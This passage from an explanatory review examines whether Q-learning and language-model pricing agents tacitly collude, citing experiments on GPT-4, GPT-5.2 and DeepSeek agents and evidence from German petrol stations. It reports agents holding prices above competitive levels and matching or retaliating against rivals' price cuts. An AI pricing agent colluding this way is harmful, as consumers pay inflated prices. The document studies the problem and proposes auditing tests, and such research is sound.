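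Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest the name self-confirming equilibrium for the trained pairs, a concept the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine set out in 1993. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to what the other would actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it only has to be the best response to what the player believes the other would do. Those beliefs must be right about what happens in settled play, but they can be wrong about situations that never arise. An agent might stay at 1.78 because its table undervalues a profitable plan, and it never discovers the error because it never tries the plan.

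They offer this as an unproven interpretation, and it fits only loosely. A Q-table contains only estimates of profit, not beliefs about the rival, and there may be no rival strategy that would make all of those estimates correct. Random exploration also takes the agents through the whole table repeatedly, so it is an exaggeration to say that they never tried the profitable deviations. They mostly tried them while the rival was still changing, so their estimates are out of date rather than missing.

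A self-confirming equilibrium is also compatible with punishment, since an agent can misjudge an elaborate plan and still judge a simple price cut correctly. In 92 percent of pairs, a table that rates a single cut as a loss is correct, mainly because the rival retaliates.

If outdated estimates keep prices high, fresh experience should bring them down. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched agents returned to their original high profits when exploration was turned back on. But both agents were then learning at once, and their estimates could have become outdated again as exploration faded. Letting one agent explore while its partner stays frozen would be a more revealing test. The best-response calculation predicts that, with enough practice, the exploring agent would usually abandon its settled strategy. If both agents then kept learning, the experiment would show whether the partner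 learned to make that change unprofitable or whether the high prices disappeared.

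## Language-model agents' stated reasons and data from real markets

A Q-table stores an estimate of each price's value but no prediction of what the rival will do. A pricing agent built on a large language model can write down such a prediction before it sets a price, and researchers can read or change it. They can therefore test for motives that can't be determined from price paths alone. Simulated agents may still behave differently from the software that firms actually use, and the best-known evidence on this question comes from German petrol stations.

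### Agents that write plans

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents compete for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each period, each agent's model receives a new prompt containing the goal, the unit cost, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits, and the notes the model wrote one period earlier. The model then writes an explanation of its reasoning, new notes and a price. The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or reveal that the rival is a computer program, and the two agents cannot exchange messages. The model never changes, so anything an agent learns about its rival must be in the price history or the notes.

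The main experiment dates from the winter of 2023–24 and used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Of the five models Fish and colleagues tried, it was the only one that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They told it to seek the highest long-run profit, using two versions of the instructions. In the "profit wording" they added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the "undercutting wording" they added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times.

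Prices ended above the Nash price with both wordings. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting wording and were higher with the profit wording, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs. Neither wording mentioned retaliation or price wars.

Results with later models have been mixed. When Fish and colleagues tested the profit wording again with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that 76 percent of DeepSeek-V3.1 runs with the profit wording ended above the Nash price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the Nash price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tested the open model gpt-oss-20b with both wordings, and prices stayed close to the Nash price.

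### Following a rival's price down

Fish and colleagues used a regression, rather than forced price cuts, to estimate how an agent's price depended on both firms' prices one period earlier. When the rival's previous price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price was about 0.010 lower with the profit wording but only 0.002 lower with the undercutting wording. The agents' own prices were also sticky, so a response faded over several periods. They consider this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme and note that the response to the rival's price was stronger with the profit wording, which also produced higher prices.

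Ordinary competition would produce a larger response than GPT-4's. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports that, between the Nash and monopoly prices, the myopic best response falls by 0.036 to 0.044 when the rival's price falls by 0.10. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b agents had no reason to punish because they were told that future profit did not count, yet their regression coefficient was 0.21, twice GPT-4's. Garra also found that DeepSeek agents responded more strongly under the wording that produced lower prices (0.165 against 0.077), the reverse of the original pattern. The regression can detect responsiveness, but it is poor evidence of punishment.

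### Changing the plan

The agents' notes look more informative. Fish and colleagues split the plans from their main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, according to a similarity measure. About 60 percent of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording. Read literally, they mean that the agent keeps its price up because a cut might provoke its rival.

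A model could write such a sentence without its price depending on it. To check, Fish and colleagues went back to points between periods 2 and 13 of finished runs, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and asked it for a new price. They used three such sentences, one of which warned against "constantly undercutting the competitor prices". Across 3,024 trials, the new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the originals. The increase was 0.058 for agents whose prompts had the undercutting wording and 0.020 for those whose prompts had the profit wording, which were presumably already inclined to avoid price wars.

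Erasing the other notes might have raised prices by itself, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In a companion experiment, Fish and colleagues erased the notes in the same way but inserted plans to undercut the rival, and prices fell by 0.038. Because the erasure was the same in both experiments, the gap of 0.077 between them must come from what the inserted sentences said. GPT-4's written plans therefore helped to cause the prices it set.

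It is less clear which part of the plan mattered. Each inserted sentence combined a prediction that a price war might follow with advice not to cut prices much or often. An agent that followed the advice and ignored the prediction would also have charged more. To separate the two effects, a researcher could insert only a prediction, such as "the competitor matches every price cut within one period", and compare the agent's prices with those it sets after reading "the competitor never responds to price cuts". If the agent charged more after the first prediction, it would be using a model of its rival to choose a price. A lookup table cannot pass this test, because it has no prediction to change. Fish and colleagues did not run this comparison, and Garra left out plan replacement because of its cost.

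Prices in periods 2 to 13 had often not settled, so the experiment also provides little evidence about why an agent later refrains from undercutting a stable high price. It does not address retaliation.

In other experiments, agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* found that open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses, but none of these models retaliated beyond ordinary competition. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the written reasoning of nine models with the statistical patterns in their prices. In two-firm markets, they found no significant relationship between how well the reasoning matched those patterns and how collusive the profits were.

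### Forcing a cut and changing the goal

GPT-5.2 was the exception in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. The researchers ran eight sessions of 100 periods with the profit wording, then copied each market, including both agents' histories and notes. In one copy they cut one agent's price by 10 percent for a single period and compared the rival's later prices with those in an undisturbed copy. They also ran sessions in which they told the agents that only current profit counted.

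| Agents | Fall in the rival's price per 1.00 of the cut | Fall in the myopic best response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, long-run profit | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, current profit only | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b, long-run profit | 0.23 | 0.41 |

GPT-5.2 agents with a long-run goal matched the whole cut. Many of their notes contained a rule for doing so, such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". The agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of their responses, compared with 2 percent when only current profit counted.

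In one session, both agents had settled at a price of 1.81. The researchers restored the session with the same price history and notes but changed the goal to current profit only. After a price cut, the rival now lowered its own price by only 0.40 for each 1.00 of the cut, about the myopic best response. With the original goal, it had matched the cut in full. The rule about matching was still in the prompt, so the agent was not simply following its notes.

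This resembles the devaluation experiments with animals, because the agent's behaviour changed as soon as later profit lost its value, without any new experience of the market. It is the best evidence in these pricing experiments that an agent's response to a rival can depend, at the moment of choice, on whether later profit has value.

The demand formula suggests that the change was mainly in the patient agent's restraint. The forced cut lowered its rival's price from 1.81 to about 1.63, and the patient agent then lowered its own price from 1.81 to 1.63. A firm that maximises only current profit, and expects its rival to repeat its last price, would charge about 1.62 without the cut and 1.54 after it. Its price would fall by less because it was not holding a high price before the cut. If the rival stays at 1.63, the patient agent earns 0.283 by matching that price and could earn 0.291 by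 charging the lower myopic best response of 1.54, so if anything it gives up a little profit by being lenient.

So concern for the future made the agent hold a high price for as long as its rival did, but did not make it charge an unusually low price to hurt the rival. The test also did not show that matching a price cut deterred it. In the restored session, the deviating agent lost 0.28 of one period's Nash profit from the cut when the agents had the long-run goal and 0.29 when only current profit counted, partly because its own later prices also changed. The comparison rests on ten forced cuts in one session, which the researchers picked afterwards for its high prices. Only two of the eight sessions settled at stable prices between Nash and monopoly.

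Experiments that vary the agents' goal from the start support the same conclusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to be patient settled about 22 percent above the competitive price, two instructed to consider only the present settled at roughly the competitive price, and mixed pairs settled about 10 percent above it. Unlike changing a Q-learner's discount factor, changing an instruction does not alter how the agent learns, so the comparison is cleaner. The instruction could still affect prices through associations the model learned from textbooks on competition. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify the mechanism, and they treat the agents' written reasoning as only suggestive.

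A milder instruction made no difference to prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices averaged 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. This is weak evidence against strategic restraint, because any firm with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit, including firms patient enough to avoid a price war.

Language-model agents could in principle also shape what their rivals learn. A rival that reads the last 100 periods might stop undercutting if they included a long, costly price war, and an agent could plan one for that purpose. None of the experiments above tests for this.

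### When retaliation pays only through the rival's later prices

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also includes an experiment in which costly retaliation had a clear purpose. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, against a scripted rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. An agent could stop the undercutting for ten periods by responding with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price.

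Such a price war sacrifices profit and is worthwhile only because the rival then behaves better. Under the demand formula, a price of 1.34 earns 0.291 against a rival charging the monopoly price, compared with 0.3375 from also charging the monopoly price and 0.412 from the best price cut.

No language model learned to answer a rival's price cut with a price war without help. The models learned to match the cut, which was profitable in the next period but did not reduce later undercutting. They had rarely tried anything harsher. In nine training runs, each model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. The researchers then replaced one response in ten with a price war and let the model learn from the profits that followed. In all four of these runs, the model began to start price wars in 30 to 58 percent of the responses it chose itself. In a further run,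 the researchers forced the price wars but left them out of the learning updates, and the model did not learn to start them.

Q-learning agents with lookup tables, which try every price, discovered the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, although they needed thirty times as much experience. These agents can therefore learn to retaliate at a loss because of how the rival then responds. But the rival was programmed to reward this, so the experiment shows that such learning is possible, not that it happens when two learning agents meet.

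Punishment can arise without being learned for that purpose, as it did in the models that had learned only to match price cuts. Their matching had never deterred a rival during training. But when the researchers paired them with copies of themselves, most kept prices high, and in four of nine cases their matching made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Other models, trained against a rival that copied their last price, learned not to undercut but did not learn to retaliate, so undercutting a copy of themselves was profitable.

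### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software had become widely available by 2017. They could not observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. They then examined how margins (price minus cost) changed after adoption.

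According to the summary in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, average margins rose gradually, by almost a third over a couple of years, where competing stations nearby had adopted the software. Margins did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone.

The difference between joint and sole adoption is the most informative result, because a sole adopter should also have benefited if the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better. The interaction between the stations' software therefore seems to matter. The slow rise in margins is what one would expect if the programs, or the people who configured them, were learning how to deal with each other.

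The simulated agents do not closely match this process, though. Prices at the stations changed about once an hour. At that rate, the million periods that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners need would take about 114 years, and the 50,000 periods that the faster neural-network agents need would take almost six. An earlier study of collusion between people found a timescale similar to the delay at the stations, so the delay is not distinctive of algorithms.

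As in the simulations, high margins do not show that anyone punishes undercutting. The larger effect when both stations adopt pricing programs could also occur because the programs never learned that undercutting is profitable, or because they follow a human-written rule to stay close to the competitor's price.

The stations' price changes alone would not show whether one station is strategically punishing another. When the wholesale price of fuel falls, neighbouring stations cut their prices at about the same time, and the slower one appears to be retaliating. A change in local demand can have the same effect. Even when one station's cut causes the other's, the second station may only be protecting its sales, as a myopic firm would.

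Researchers could identify retaliation if an outside event changed one seller's price and nothing else. Suppose a software fault lowers the price at one station by five cents for an afternoon, while its costs and local demand stay the same. Researchers could compare its neighbour's later prices with those of similar stations whose neighbours had no fault. A drop that appeared only next to the faulty station would be a response to the cut. To tell whether that response was punishment or ordinary competition, they would also need to estimate local demand and use it to calculate the faulty station's losses and the neighbour's myopic best response.

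Faults that raise a price would be just as useful, because the simulated Q-learners start price wars after price increases too. With enough faults of both kinds, researchers could check whether stations respond differently when both use the software than when only one does.

None of this would show why the software retaliates, because the tests for that require access to the program. For agents that cannot be copied, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* suggests auditing them in a replica of their market, or forcing price changes in some markets and comparing those with similar markets, though the results would be less precise.
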